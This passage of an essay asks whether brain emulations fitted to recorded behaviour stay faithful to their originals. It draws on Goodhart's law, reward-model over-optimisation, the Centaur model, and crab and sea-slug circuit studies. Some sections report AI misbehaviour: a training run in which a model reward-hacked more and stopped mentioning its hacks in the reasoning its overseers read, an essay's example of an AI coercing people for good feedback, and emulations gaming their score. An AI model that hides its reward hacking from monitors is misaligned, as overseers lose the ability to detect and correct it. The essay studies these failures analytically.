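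An adversarial failure would require an emulation that could influence its own score. A few fitted synapses could not do that, but an emulated person who could hold a conversation might realise that the modellers were testing them and discarding versions that seemed wrong. The person might then act the way they remembered acting, or the way they thought the modellers expected, so the score would partly measure how well they could play a role.

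*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful, and that regressional failure does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is partly right here. In the example with bell-curve noise, the score exaggerated the winner's fidelity but still pointed towards better candidates, so it had hardly ceased to be a good measure. The missing synapse is more worrying because in that example the score favoured the wrong value.

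### How reward models fail

Researchers have measured Goodhart effects most carefully in language models. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then optimise a language model to produce answers the reward model rates highly, using the rating as a proxy for human approval.

Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the team replaced them with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller proxy models on most of those comparisons and optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies. They could then see how the gold rating, which stood for what people really wanted, changed as the proxy rating went up.

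They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the team measured the distance d between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The gold rating R followed

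best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first and β how quickly the proxy's mistakes catch up. With best-of-n, the gold rating rises until d = α/2β and then falls, returning to its starting value at d = α/β. The proxy rating goes on rising after the gold rating has started to fall.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

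Bell-curve noise alone cannot explain the fall, because under the rule given earlier the gold rating would always rise with the proxy rating. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to rate longer answers higher, even past the point where extra length helps.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, had much the same effect on the gold rating as stopping early.

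These results date from 2022 and come from models far weaker than today's. Gao and colleagues thought their models could not use adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. Later theory has looked more closely at the kinds of error a proxy can make. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a version of the law that does not assume the proxy's error is independent of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which it cites, found that penalising distance from the starting model does not solve the problem when very large errors are common. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, call causality a central question for this research.

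Gao and colleagues could see where the gold rating peaked because they had a gold model to compute it. An emulation project would lack this check once the original person had died, because nobody could ask them what they would have done. The modellers would see the score rise without knowing whether fidelity had begun to fall.

### When training hides the problem

A more recent case involves the reasoning that current language models often write out before they answer. Developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training acts on this written reasoning. The estimate comes from an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

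During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model's use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%, which on its own would have looked like an improvement.

One small run is limited evidence, but in a similar run where Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end of training as at the start. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the first run.

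Modellers might be tempted to train away evidence of a fault in an emulation. Suppose the emulation keeps making resentful remarks that the original never made, which might mean that some parameter is badly wrong. If the modellers fit the emulation until the remarks stop, they may have corrected that parameter, or they may have made the emulation better at keeping its resentment to itself. The transcripts would look the same in either case, and the modellers would no longer have the remarks that could have helped them find the fault.

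### Imitation and reward

Reward hacking, however, occurs in systems trained on reward, and behavioural fitting normally uses imitation. The difference matters because a reward keeps increasing as the system does more of whatever earns it, whereas an imitation loss penalises the system for overshooting its target.

Suppose a person criticises friends' bad ideas openly 70% of the time and otherwise keeps quiet. If the loss is −log p, as in language-model pretraining, an emulation that speaks up 70% of the time has an average loss of 0.61. One that speaks up 90% of the time has a loss of 0.76, so fitting would pull it back towards 70%. A reward for candour would instead push it towards 100%, which would make it a less accurate copy of the person even if it also became a more candid adviser.

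An imitation loss can still mislead when there are few recordings. With only ten of these occasions on record, there is about a one in seven chance that the person spoke up on at least nine, in which case the fit would make the emulation too outspoken. More recordings would reduce this error but would not correct a badly designed reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about future AI that would learn from rewards as brains do, argues that such a system could fit its reward function too well and exploit the function's mistakes. The essay gives the example of an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good feedback, and says the usual remedies for overfitting would not help.

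Training an emulation to imitate its original becomes more like training it on a reward when another network judges the imitation. Comparing long conversations word by word is difficult, so modellers might train a judge to recognise the original's transcripts, then use it as a reward model and raise the emulation's rating by reinforcement learning. If the judge had learned that the original often said "to be fair", an emulation that said it in every sentence might get a higher rating than the real person. Modellers could check for this kind of caricature by having the judge rate real transcripts that it had not seen in training and seeing whether the emulation scored higher.

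Some projects might also fit an emulation to its original and then reward it for being useful to customers. The reward adds a target on which the emulation can outscore the original.

### Good fits that hide bad models

Some people who want brain emulation to succeed have raised a similar worry. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about a plan to upload people before 2040, included Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap. One participant says that when a simulation disagrees with the biological system it is meant to reproduce, the simulator may have a bug, the scan or the biological recordings may be wrong, or the model may lack some mechanism that nobody has thought of.

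The participant fears that researchers will respond with endless parameter-fiddling and "optimization that might hide bad models by really good fits of floppy biological systems". They would then have a better fit but no idea what to investigate next, so the participant wants data that identify the right explanation as well as the right parameters.

One participant in the dialogue is more hopeful, arguing that an emulation's biological structure gives us good reason to expect it to work like a human mind, and that experimenters could check whether its responses have the normal causes. The same participant suggests, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the simplest way to fake many things is to be the real thing. Huang and colleagues' finding that harder tasks made networks' dynamics more alike gives this some support. But no amount of fitting can make an emulation with a missing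 mechanism the real thing, and the simplest way to improve its score may then be to introduce a compensating error.

One proposal in the dialogue would let researchers measure how misleading a good score can be. They would build an artificial network that performs a known computation, convert it into a realistic model of a brain circuit, and simulate a scan of that circuit. Another team would try to reconstruct the network from the simulated scan. Since the researchers would know the original network, they could compare the reconstruction's score with its true fidelity, much as Gao and colleagues compared their proxy and gold ratings. But the scan and the circuit would both be simplified, so the test could not reveal mechanisms that nobody had thought to include.

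### What limits the damage

Modellers can allow for luck by using what they knew before the tests. *Embedded Agency (2019)* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because modellers can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine prior knowledge with new evidence, to calculate how much to discount a high score. Suppose candidate A scored 4 in one session and candidate B averaged 3 over nine sessions. With the variances used earlier, A's expected fidelity is 2 and B's is 2.7, so the modellers should choose B.

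Prior knowledge about the parameters can also limit compensation. If the visible synapse's size suggests a strength of 3, modellers can add a penalty to the loss for moving away from that value:

L = (4 − w)² + (w − 3)²

The best value of w is now 3.5, and the emulation gives 3.5 where the original gave 4. The remaining mismatch is useful because it shows the modellers that the recordings and the anatomy disagree. The remedy depends on the prior being right. A prior based on other people's brains could pull a correct value towards the average and make the emulation more ordinary than the person it came from.

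A model with few free parameters has less room to fit noise. Suppose modellers fit p parameters to n measurements whose noise has variance σ². In the simplest case, a linear model with the right equations, the average squared errors are

on the data used for fitting: σ²(1 − p/n)

on new data of the same kind: σ²(1 + p/n)

With 1,000 measurements and 10 parameters, the expected error is 0.99σ² on the fitted data and 1.01σ² on new data, so the fit only slightly understates the error on new data. With 500 parameters, the values are 0.5σ² and 1.5σ², a threefold difference. The fly-brain model by Shiu and colleagues had a single fitted scale factor, which is one reason to trust it. But the formulas hold only if the model's equations are right. The model with the missing synapse also had only one free parameter, and the fit gave that parameter the wrong value.

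Stopping the fit early can also help. Modellers set aside some recordings, fit to the rest, and stop when the match to the reserved recordings no longer improves. An emulation has an advantage over a language model because its fit can start from typical biological values instead of random numbers. If the modellers stop before the parameters have moved far from those values, the parameters will still be biologically plausible.

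The reserved recordings can show that the fit has begun to follow noise, but not that it contains a compensating error, if the same inputs fire together in them too. In the example, the match to the reserved recordings would keep improving until the visible synapse reached 4, so the modellers would have no reason to stop at 3. To find the mistake, they would need a recording in which only one of the inputs fired.

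## Where a fitted emulation could depart from its original

To find the missing synapse in the earlier example, modellers needed a recording in which only one of the two inputs fired. Equivalent recordings for a person's values are mostly impossible to make, because an emulation might face situations that almost no human has faced, such as gaining power over millions of people, thinking for what feels like centuries, or meeting a copy of itself.

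### Choices missing from the record

Fitting constrains a parameter only to the extent that the parameter affects something on record. Values are hard to pin down this way because decency and self-interest often recommend the same act. Suppose, as a simplification, that a person keeps a promise whenever

w + c · s > b

where b is what they would gain by breaking it, w is how much they care about keeping their word, s is the chance that others find out, and c is how much they would mind being found out. The original has w = 8 and c = 2, but the modellers' fit gives the emulation w = 2 and c = 8. The table shows how large a gain each would turn down.

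| Chance of discovery | Original | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 9 | 6 |
| 0% | 8 | 2 |

When discovery is certain, the emulation and the original keep the same promises. When the chance of discovery is 90%, they behave differently only if the gain from breaking a promise is between 9.2 and 9.8, a difference a modeller could easily attribute to mood. But someone who controls the courts and the newspapers can bring the chance of discovery close to zero. In that position, the emulation would break a promise for a quarter of the gain the original would need.

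No real brain has a single number for conscience, and an emulation's measured wiring would rule out many wrong combinations of parameter values. But more recording would not remove the bias in the record of behaviour, because people know that others may find out what they do in front of a researcher. Diaries and private messages help a little, though their writers choose what to include.

The behavioural record also lacks long reflection. People do change their minds about what matters, but they have only one lifetime to do it in, and most have little time for it. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would live through a century in a year. Copying raises questions no human has ever had to answer, such as whether to share a marriage with one's copy or let someone switch the copy off.

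Relying on even an exact copy would be risky in these situations, since nobody knows how the original would have handled them. But everything people knew about the original's character would still be relevant to predicting what the copy would do. If they relied on a fitted emulation instead, they would also have to ask whether the fitting had preserved that character.

### Crab circuits under heat

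Biologists can check whether nervous systems that behave alike in familiar conditions also behave alike in unfamiliar ones, though nobody can test this on human values yet. They use a perturbation, a deliberate disturbance such as heating a circuit or silencing a cell. One well-studied case is the crab's pyloric circuit, which can produce nearly the same rhythm with many different parameter settings.

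Heat is a demanding test because it affects every ion channel at once, and by different amounts. Biologists describe a process's sensitivity to temperature by its Q10, the factor by which it speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If one channel has a Q10 of 2 and another a Q10 of 3, warming them by 16 °C speeds them up by factors of

2^1.6 ≈ 3.0 and 3^1.6 ≈ 5.8

so two channels that worked well together in the cold may no longer do so.

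Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reviews her laboratory's experiments on crabs whose ion channel strengths vary two- to sixfold between animals. Virtually all the crabs respond alike when experimenters warm the circuit from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm speeds up while the neurons keep their order and relative timing. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, differently in each animal. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, show one such breakdown at 31 °C, in which one type of neuron fell silent, another almost did, and a third fired without pausing. The normal rhythm returned when the circuit cooled to 11 °C.

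An animal's history also affects the temperature at which its circuit crashes. Crab circuits recorded in 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31 °C, but those recorded in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had a strong rhythm at that temperature. All of them looked normal at 11 °C, the laboratory's usual working temperature. Marder writes that normal activity can hide "cryptic changes" that only a later, extreme perturbation reveals.

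The crab experiments show that a good match under ordinary conditions, even over a range of 16 °C, need not extend much further. But a crab's stomach rhythm is very different from a human decision, and a crash is a breakdown rather than a change of character. As a human parallel, Marder notes that heat that barely affects most people can bring on symptoms in those with multiple sclerosis or a tendency to seizures. She speculates that post-traumatic stress may likewise leave a brain closer to breakdown, without obvious symptoms until some new stress occurs.

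### Fitted models outside their range

An emulation's builders would have to search for parameter values that a crab develops as it grows. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) used an evolutionary search to find models with a normal pyloric rhythm at 10 °C. They chose 36 of these models and then looked for temperature sensitivities (Q10 values) that preserved the rhythm up to 25 °C. Each model needed 31 channel and synapse strengths and 24 Q10 values.

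All 36 models worked over the whole range. Above that range, some fell silent and others fired irregularly. In the two failures that the team examined most closely, the same neuron stopped, but different currents were active when it did.

The models also differed in ways that were not visible within the range. In one model, a potassium current played a large part in ending a burst at 10 °C, but a different potassium current had taken over that role by 25 °C, while the rhythm's timing stayed about the same. Deleting a current could therefore have different effects at different temperatures. Without its calcium-dependent potassium current, one model kept its rhythm at 10 °C but fell silent at 25 °C. For most of the currents, deletion had different effects at the two temperatures in about half the models.

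One model also stayed in an abnormal firing pattern after the team heated it to 35 °C and began cooling it. It didn't recover until about 20 °C, although it had worked properly at some higher temperatures during heating. An emulation with this property could pass a set of tests before a crisis and fail the same tests afterwards.

### One hidden synapse in a sea slug

In crabs, it is hard to tell which of many differences causes a particular crash. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, traced much of one hidden difference in the sea slug *Tritonia* to a single synapse. *Tritonia* escapes danger by swimming, bending its whole body back and forth. Healthy animals swim in much the same way, but after the team cut a nerve connecting two parts of the brain, some could barely swim and others were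 hardly affected. The variation in the number of bends, relative to the average, rose from 0.21 to 0.64. *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* reports that the cut disables swimming in about half the animals tested.

The explanation involves a neuron called VSI, whose long fibre runs through the nerve that the team cut. Signals can start at either end of this fibre. Another neuron inhibits the end near VSI's cell body, and if that inhibition is strong, the signals start at the far end. An intact animal can swim either way, but after the cut, signals from the far end cannot get through, so an animal that relied on them swims badly. Across 26 preparations, the strength of this inhibition accounted for 44% of the variation in how much the swimming rhythm suffered.

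The team then strengthened the inhibition artificially, using a computer to inject current into living neurons as a stronger synapse would. With the nerve intact, this did not significantly change the number of bursts in the rhythm. After the cut, circuits with the added inhibition lost 58% of their bursts, compared with 25% without it. Weakening the inhibition did lengthen the rhythm in intact circuits, by about a quarter. A record of normal swimming could therefore help rule out a synapse that was too weak, but not one that was too strong.

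The result is partly reassuring for emulation, because a scan might reveal a synapse's strength from its size. But someone fitting that strength to normal swimming would have no reason to prefer a value that would preserve swimming after the cut.

### Which hidden parameters matter

Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, looked for general patterns in 7,690 simulated circuits. Each had two neurons that inhibit each other and so take turns firing, an arrangement common in circuits for breathing and walking. All the circuits alternated in nearly the same way, though their channels and synapses differed. In one cell of each circuit, the researchers varied the seven channel types one at a time, reducing each type's strength to zero in 15 steps and doubling it in another 15.

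Reducing the H current disrupted the circuits most. This current helps a neuron recover from inhibition, and the altered cell usually fell silent without enough of it. Increasing one of the calcium currents barely affected most circuits. Many of the other changes silenced the unaltered cell, so researchers could not predict the effect of a wrong parameter from the cell that contained it.

A circuit's resistance to one change usually said little about its resistance to another, with some exceptions among channels that do similar jobs. An emulation's success on one kind of stress test would therefore be weak evidence about how it would do on the rest. However, a simple statistical model given the hidden parameters (the strengths of the channels and synapses) could usually tell the most stable fifth of circuits from the least stable fifth, with an accuracy between 67% and 91% depending on the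 change.

The pyloric rhythm seems to tolerate errors in synaptic strengths better than errors in ion channel strengths. However, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* changed 27 channel strengths at once but only 7 synaptic strengths, which may explain part of the difference. The synapses were also all inhibitory, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds in the cortex, where excitation matters more.

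### Drift over time

An emulation could also depart from its original just by running for long enough, even in ordinary situations. Neurons signal in milliseconds, but lasting changes in synaptic strength develop over minutes to hours, and synapses form and disappear over days to weeks. Fitting to an hour's interview would constrain the fast dynamics but leave the plasticity rules almost unconstrained, because the interview contains an enormous number of fast events and very few slow ones.

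A small error in a plasticity rule can build up. Suppose a synapse gains 0.01 in strength each day and loses a fraction k of the strength it already has:

w_tomorrow = w_today + 0.01 − k · w_today

In the original, k is 0.01, so a synapse of strength 1 stays at 1. The emulation's synapse also starts at 1, but its builders have set k to 0.005.

| Time running | Original | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
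| Half an hour | 1 | 1.0001 |
| 1 day | 1 | 1.005 |
| 30 days | 1 | 1.14 |
| 1 year | 1 | 1.84 |
| 10 years | 1 | 2.00 |

In a half-hour test the error is one part in ten thousand, too small for anyone to notice. After a year the synapse is 84% too strong. The drift levels off at twice the correct strength because the daily loss catches up with the gain. A whole brain might not stabilise this way, because changed synapses alter what the emulation does, which alters its experiences, which change its synapses again.

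Decades of letters or video can show how a person changed, but they are hard to use for testing a plasticity rule because the scan captures the brain only at death. To test a rule against the person's development from 30 to 60, modellers would have to start the emulation from the brain as it was at 30, which nobody scanned. They could try to fit that earlier brain as well, but this would add a vast number of unknowns. If they start from the scan instead, they have no later record to compare the emulation with, because the person has died.

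Critics who make the gap-filling argument imagine an emulation that behaves just like a human over 30 seconds but slowly diverges over longer periods. Its builders did not know how human neurons learn, so they trained a substitute that learns about as well. It could remain intelligent while learning different things from its experience than the original would have.

Long-term drug use is a milder comparison. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories, but people who take them are still recognisably themselves. An emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might likewise be coherent and familiar, but learn differently and have different moods and personality. The comparison may be too optimistic, because a drug acts on a brain whose other mechanisms are all human. Wrong rules could also push an emulation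 into states that no living brain can enter.

An emulation would need other slow processes besides learning. Alonso, Rue and Marder (2023), in *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage*, point out that neurons live for decades while their channel proteins last only hours, days or weeks. Neurons must therefore keep regulating how many channels they contain. *Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties* reports that, in computer models, this regulation could store a trace of past disturbances. The model neurons' ordinary activity looked unchanged, but they recovered faster when the same disturbance recurred. If human neurons do something similar, a person's past illnesses or periods of stress might affect how they cope with the next one, without showing in a standard scan or an ordinary conversation.

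Builders could prevent drift by switching off all slow change in the emulation. It might then behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would form no lasting memories. It therefore could not do the long reflection that makes a trustworthy emulation attractive.

### Intelligence without the rest

The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, may be the easiest part to get working. Its structure is fairly uniform, so a model that works in one area might need only small changes to work in others. Its contribution to solving problems is also easy to test. It is much harder to check whether an emulation gets angry at the right times, or whether its anger fades as the original's did.

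Care and motivation also depend on structures beneath the cortex, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. These contain many small, specialised groups of cells and rely heavily on neuromodulation, which a standard scan largely misses. A project could therefore produce an emulation that is good at reasoning before it has reproduced what made the original person kind.

Fitting to behaviour could conceal a difference in motivation between the emulation and the original. The original's cortex would contain detailed knowledge of how they spoke to people they cared about. If modellers fitted the emulation to transcripts, they might arrive at settings in which the cortex supplied the right words with little concern behind them. The cortex does not work alone, so an emulation with no working motivation might do nothing at all, which testers would notice. They would be less likely to notice an emulation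 that had enough drive to pursue goals but was less reluctant than the original to hurt people.

### The case that brains are robust

Human brains often keep working despite damage or drugs, unlike most of the systems discussed so far. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, and many take drugs for years that alter their brain chemistry without completely changing their character, although damage in some places does change people profoundly. People also differ from one another in their channels, receptors and genes. If humans vary as much as crabs do, a fitted value that is wrong by a factor of two might lie well within the healthy range, and the emulation would then differ from its original no more than a sibling does.

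Damaged circuits can also recover. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* studied crab circuits that experimenters had cut off from their neuromodulators. Within about 24 hours the rhythm had returned almost to normal, and the circuits also regained their tolerance of temperature changes. *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* found that the swimming circuit in sea slugs recruited additional neurons after the cut, and that animals which recruited more recovered better.

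This is a good reason not to expect every wrong parameter to ruin an emulation. But a brain's robustness depends partly on mechanisms that a scan leaves out. In *Neuromodulation to the Rescue*, Städele, Heigele and Stein (2015) showed that modest warming can stop the rhythm of a crab's isolated stomach circuit because too much charge leaks out of its neurons, and that neuromodulatory input restores the rhythm. A model of the isolated circuit might match the animal perfectly in the cold but lack the neuromodulation that keeps the rhythm going at higher temperatures.

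*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful example, in which simulated networks had to switch from a gallop to a trot. Neurons that behave alike can respond unpredictably to the same signal, so the team used a controller that adjusted each neuron's channels according to that neuron's state. It worked in 200 networks whose channel strengths varied up to fivefold. With the right regulation, an emulation might not need every channel to be exact. Its builders would still need to know what state the regulation should aim for, and that target may be part of what makes a person who they are.

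Natural variation also differs from fitting error in how the parameters were selected. Every living crab's parameters are the product of evolution and development, which favour combinations that work together in all the conditions crabs commonly meet. Alonso and Marder note that random searches rarely find combinations that keep working as temperature changes. A fitted emulation's parameters would have been tested only in the ways its builders thought of.

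Even if every departure fell within the ordinary human range, the emulation could still resemble someone whom nobody would trust with great power. The safety argument depends on choosing a trustworthy original, and an emulation that turned out to be a different normal person would lose much of the benefit of that choice.

### A different person or only a resemblance

An emulation that differs from its original might be a slightly different person, or it might only resemble one. More conversations of the kind used for the fit would not settle which. Better evidence would come from disturbances whose effects on human memory and mood are fairly well known, such as a night without sleep or a dose of a sedative. Modellers could leave data on those effects out of the fit, then simulate the sedative's action on its receptors. If the emulation became drowsy and forgetful as people do, that would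 suggest human mechanisms at work. If it stayed alert, or entered a state never seen in a patient, the resemblance would seem shallow.

*Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* recommends a similar approach for single neurons. Its model neurons initially fired in similar patterns but responded differently when the surrounding potassium level changed, and the paper argues that comparing neurons by their molecular markers alone is not enough. Modellers would need to use many different disturbances, because the resistance of Onasch and Gjorgjieva's circuits to one change revealed little about how they would respond to another.

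The modellers could also let the emulation run for months and see whether it forgets, forms habits and gets over disappointments at roughly human rates. Normal results would support the view that it was a person, but not necessarily the right one. To test whether it was the right one, the modellers would need records of the original in situations unlike those used for the fit, such as a bereavement or a period in charge of other people. If the emulation differed from those records no more than a sibling of the original would have, it could fairly be called "a slightly different person".

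Examining a circuit's internal activity can sometimes reveal a weakness before the circuit fails. In the sea slugs, recordings from the neuron VSI showed which end its signals started from before the nerve was cut. Circuits whose VSI signals all started near the cell body later coped better with the cut than those whose signals all started at the far end. Modellers can inspect every neuron in an emulation, but they have few recordings from living people for comparison.

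When an emulation has just met its own copy, there is no range of human behaviour to compare its response with. The modellers could only argue indirectly that the mechanisms behind its ordinary choices were human and that the same mechanisms would still operate.

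## How far the worry matches the one about language models

Language models can answer many everyday moral questions much as people do, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Some AI safety researchers worry that the models produce these answers through inner workings unlike a person's. A model could then agree with people on familiar questions but extend their values to new ones differently than people would. The same could be true of an emulation partly fitted to behaviour, since its builders would also have kept whatever parameter settings made the output match.

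*Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes another version of the worry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a person is harder than being one. A diner only has to choose a dish, but a system predicting that choice has to estimate the probability of each dish. One run of a simulated diner would not reveal those probabilities, so the system would have to run the simulation many times or find a cleverer way to calculate them. Training on prediction could therefore produce an "alien actress", a system that is smarter than the people it plays and has little in common with them.

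That argument applies less to an emulation. Its builders fix the equations and the wiring in advance, so fitting can change how the simulated person chooses but can't turn the simulation into a system that predicts the person instead. An alien actress would be a concern mainly if the builders attached a large trainable network, such as a speech decoder. The simpler worry, that different inner workings can produce the same recorded behaviour, applies to both emulations and language models.

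### From text to measured mechanism

How serious the worry is depends partly on where a system's parameters come from. The table runs from the least direct evidence about a brain's inner workings to the most direct.

| Source of the parameters | Example | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Text | An ordinary language model | What people chose to write |
| Recorded behaviour | Centaur, a language model further trained on psychology experiments | What people did, choice by choice |
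| Neural activity | The planned Stanford model of the human brain | A partial record of the process behind the behaviour |
| Measured mechanism | The fly-brain model by Shiu and colleagues | The wiring that carries out the process |

A human emulation would span more than one row. Its wiring would come from measurement, but its plasticity rules might come from recorded behaviour, and its builders might use brain scans to set some of the rest. Anyone deciding how far to trust it would need to know which parts of its behaviour depend on which source.

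*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* explains the value of neural recordings by analogy with distillation, in which developers train one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Distillation works well partly because the developers can use the teacher's internal activity as well as its answers. Electrodes in a volunteer's brain would give a similar but much less complete view of a human teacher's internal activity. The essay suggests first testing the idea on artificial networks by giving the student only a noisy, incomplete record of the teacher's internal activity.

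### What the uploading researchers disagreed about

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about uploading people before 2040, the host asked whether researchers could skip much of the neuroscience by training a very large network to predict neural activity, as language models predict words.

Lisa Thiergart, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a network about the size of GPT-4 or its successor might manage this if anyone could collect enough good recordings. But she worried that training would produce a network that had similar inputs and outputs but worked differently inside and "behaves unpredictably in unseen situations". This could happen without any intention to deceive. She thought biological structure gave a better reason to trust an emulation, and that the reason was stronger the more faithfully the emulation reproduced that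 structure.

The researcher known as davidad, whose plan they were discussing, largely agreed. He thought a network trained on neural activity could still go wrong in new conditions, although neural activity was a slightly better target than words because it carries more information about the processes that generate behaviour. In his view, the important change comes when researchers measure the physical causes of the brain's information processing, because they can then deduce what the brain will do instead of generalising from examples.

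A lock illustrates the difference. Someone who has measured its pins can work out whether a new key will open it, even a key unlike any tried before, while someone who has only seen some keys work and others fail has to guess.

Davidad added that deduction removes inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Behavioural fitting brings it back. When modellers fitted the two-parameter neuron to steady inputs, their first guess determined which of the many perfect matches they found. An emulation with parameters fitted this way would be deductive only in its measured parts, and a prediction that also depended on the fitted parts would be no more reliable than those parts.

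Even davidad's plan isn't purely deductive, because a machine-learning team would learn how to turn a map of the brain's membranes and proteins into equations that predict its activity. But experimenters could check the results against real cells, as they could with the structural approach that Zanichelli and colleagues favour.

Anders Sandberg was more optimistic about the result. He distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look and behave like humans but work differently. He thought an emulation's structure made the human-like outcome more likely. People know roughly how human minds go wrong, so they would have some chance of recognising a fault. Sandberg expected that a few more years of practice at telling when language models really understand something would help researchers design tests for emulations.

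His main argument, that the simplest way to fake many human traits is to have them, seems stronger for emulations than for language models, because what is simplest depends on what a system starts with. A language model starts with random numbers, so training may more easily produce a good description of grief than anything that works like grief. An emulation that already has most of a person's emotional circuits might need only small adjustments to grieve as the person did. But if the scan missed the chemistry those circuits depend on, fitting might make the emulation say the right things without feeling grief.

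### The case for copying by example

Some supporters of emulation would like to rely on fitting much more. They argue that a system's behaviour in enough varied situations indirectly encodes the structure that produced it. A network trained on the right examples could therefore recover at least part of that structure without anyone measuring every receptor.

They point out that something like this already happens. The captions people write for photographs reflect how human vision divides up a scene, and a network trained on millions of them learns some of the same divisions. For a fuller test, researchers could fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, build a matching simulation, and train a network to control a simulated mouse the way the real mouse's brain controls its body. A second network could then learn to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans, so that later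 copies would draw on both anatomy and behaviour.

This is a serious alternative to building up a brain from its cells, and some evidence supports it. When Lappalainen and colleagues copied sparse artificial networks and retrained the copies, the copies came to work much like the originals, but they had started with the originals' wiring.

Recovering part of the structure may not be enough either, because the examples would contain far more quick reactions than slow changes of belief. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds like a human to every possible input. The proof does not rule out a good match in the situations that matter most, but it means nobody can assume the match will extend to all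 the others.

### A language model fitted to human choices

Centaur is the best-studied attempt to fit a general model to human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text. A typical record describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant chose each time and how many points they won.

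The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters, and left them all unchanged. They added small trainable components called low-rank adapters, with 0.15% as many parameters, or roughly 100 million. They trained these so that the model gave a higher probability to what each person chose next.

They measured success with the −log p loss, where lower is better. They compared the results with those of the original Llama and of models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

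| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On new participants, Centaur's loss of 0.44 means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. Its results on new stories and an added option show that it had learned more than the details of particular experiments.

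Centaur's improvement over Llama on logical reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that it predicts people well. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers. If the experiment also offered five, giving each answer an equal chance would score ln 5, or about 1.61, which is slightly better than Centaur's score.

An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), describes six further kinds of experiment outside the training data, including moral decisions, in which the model captured people's behaviour. The team then used the model's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people playing a game, and it predicted them better than Llama's did. Training on behaviour alone had apparently made the model's internal activity somewhat more useful for predicting a human brain's. That is evidence for the distillation argument, although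 a linear prediction of brain activity can succeed even when the two systems work differently.

### Where Centaur stops resembling people

Schröder and colleagues tested whether Centaur's moral judgements depended on the meaning of a sentence or its wording. They took 30 short descriptions of behaviour and changed a few words in each to alter the meaning greatly. For example, they changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in a description of working to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave the same task to four language models.

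Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original descriptions, but at only 0.61 on the reworded ones. People changed their ratings by an average of 2.20 points, and Centaur by only 1.25. People's average rating of the campaign for prisoners fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, another of the models, fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

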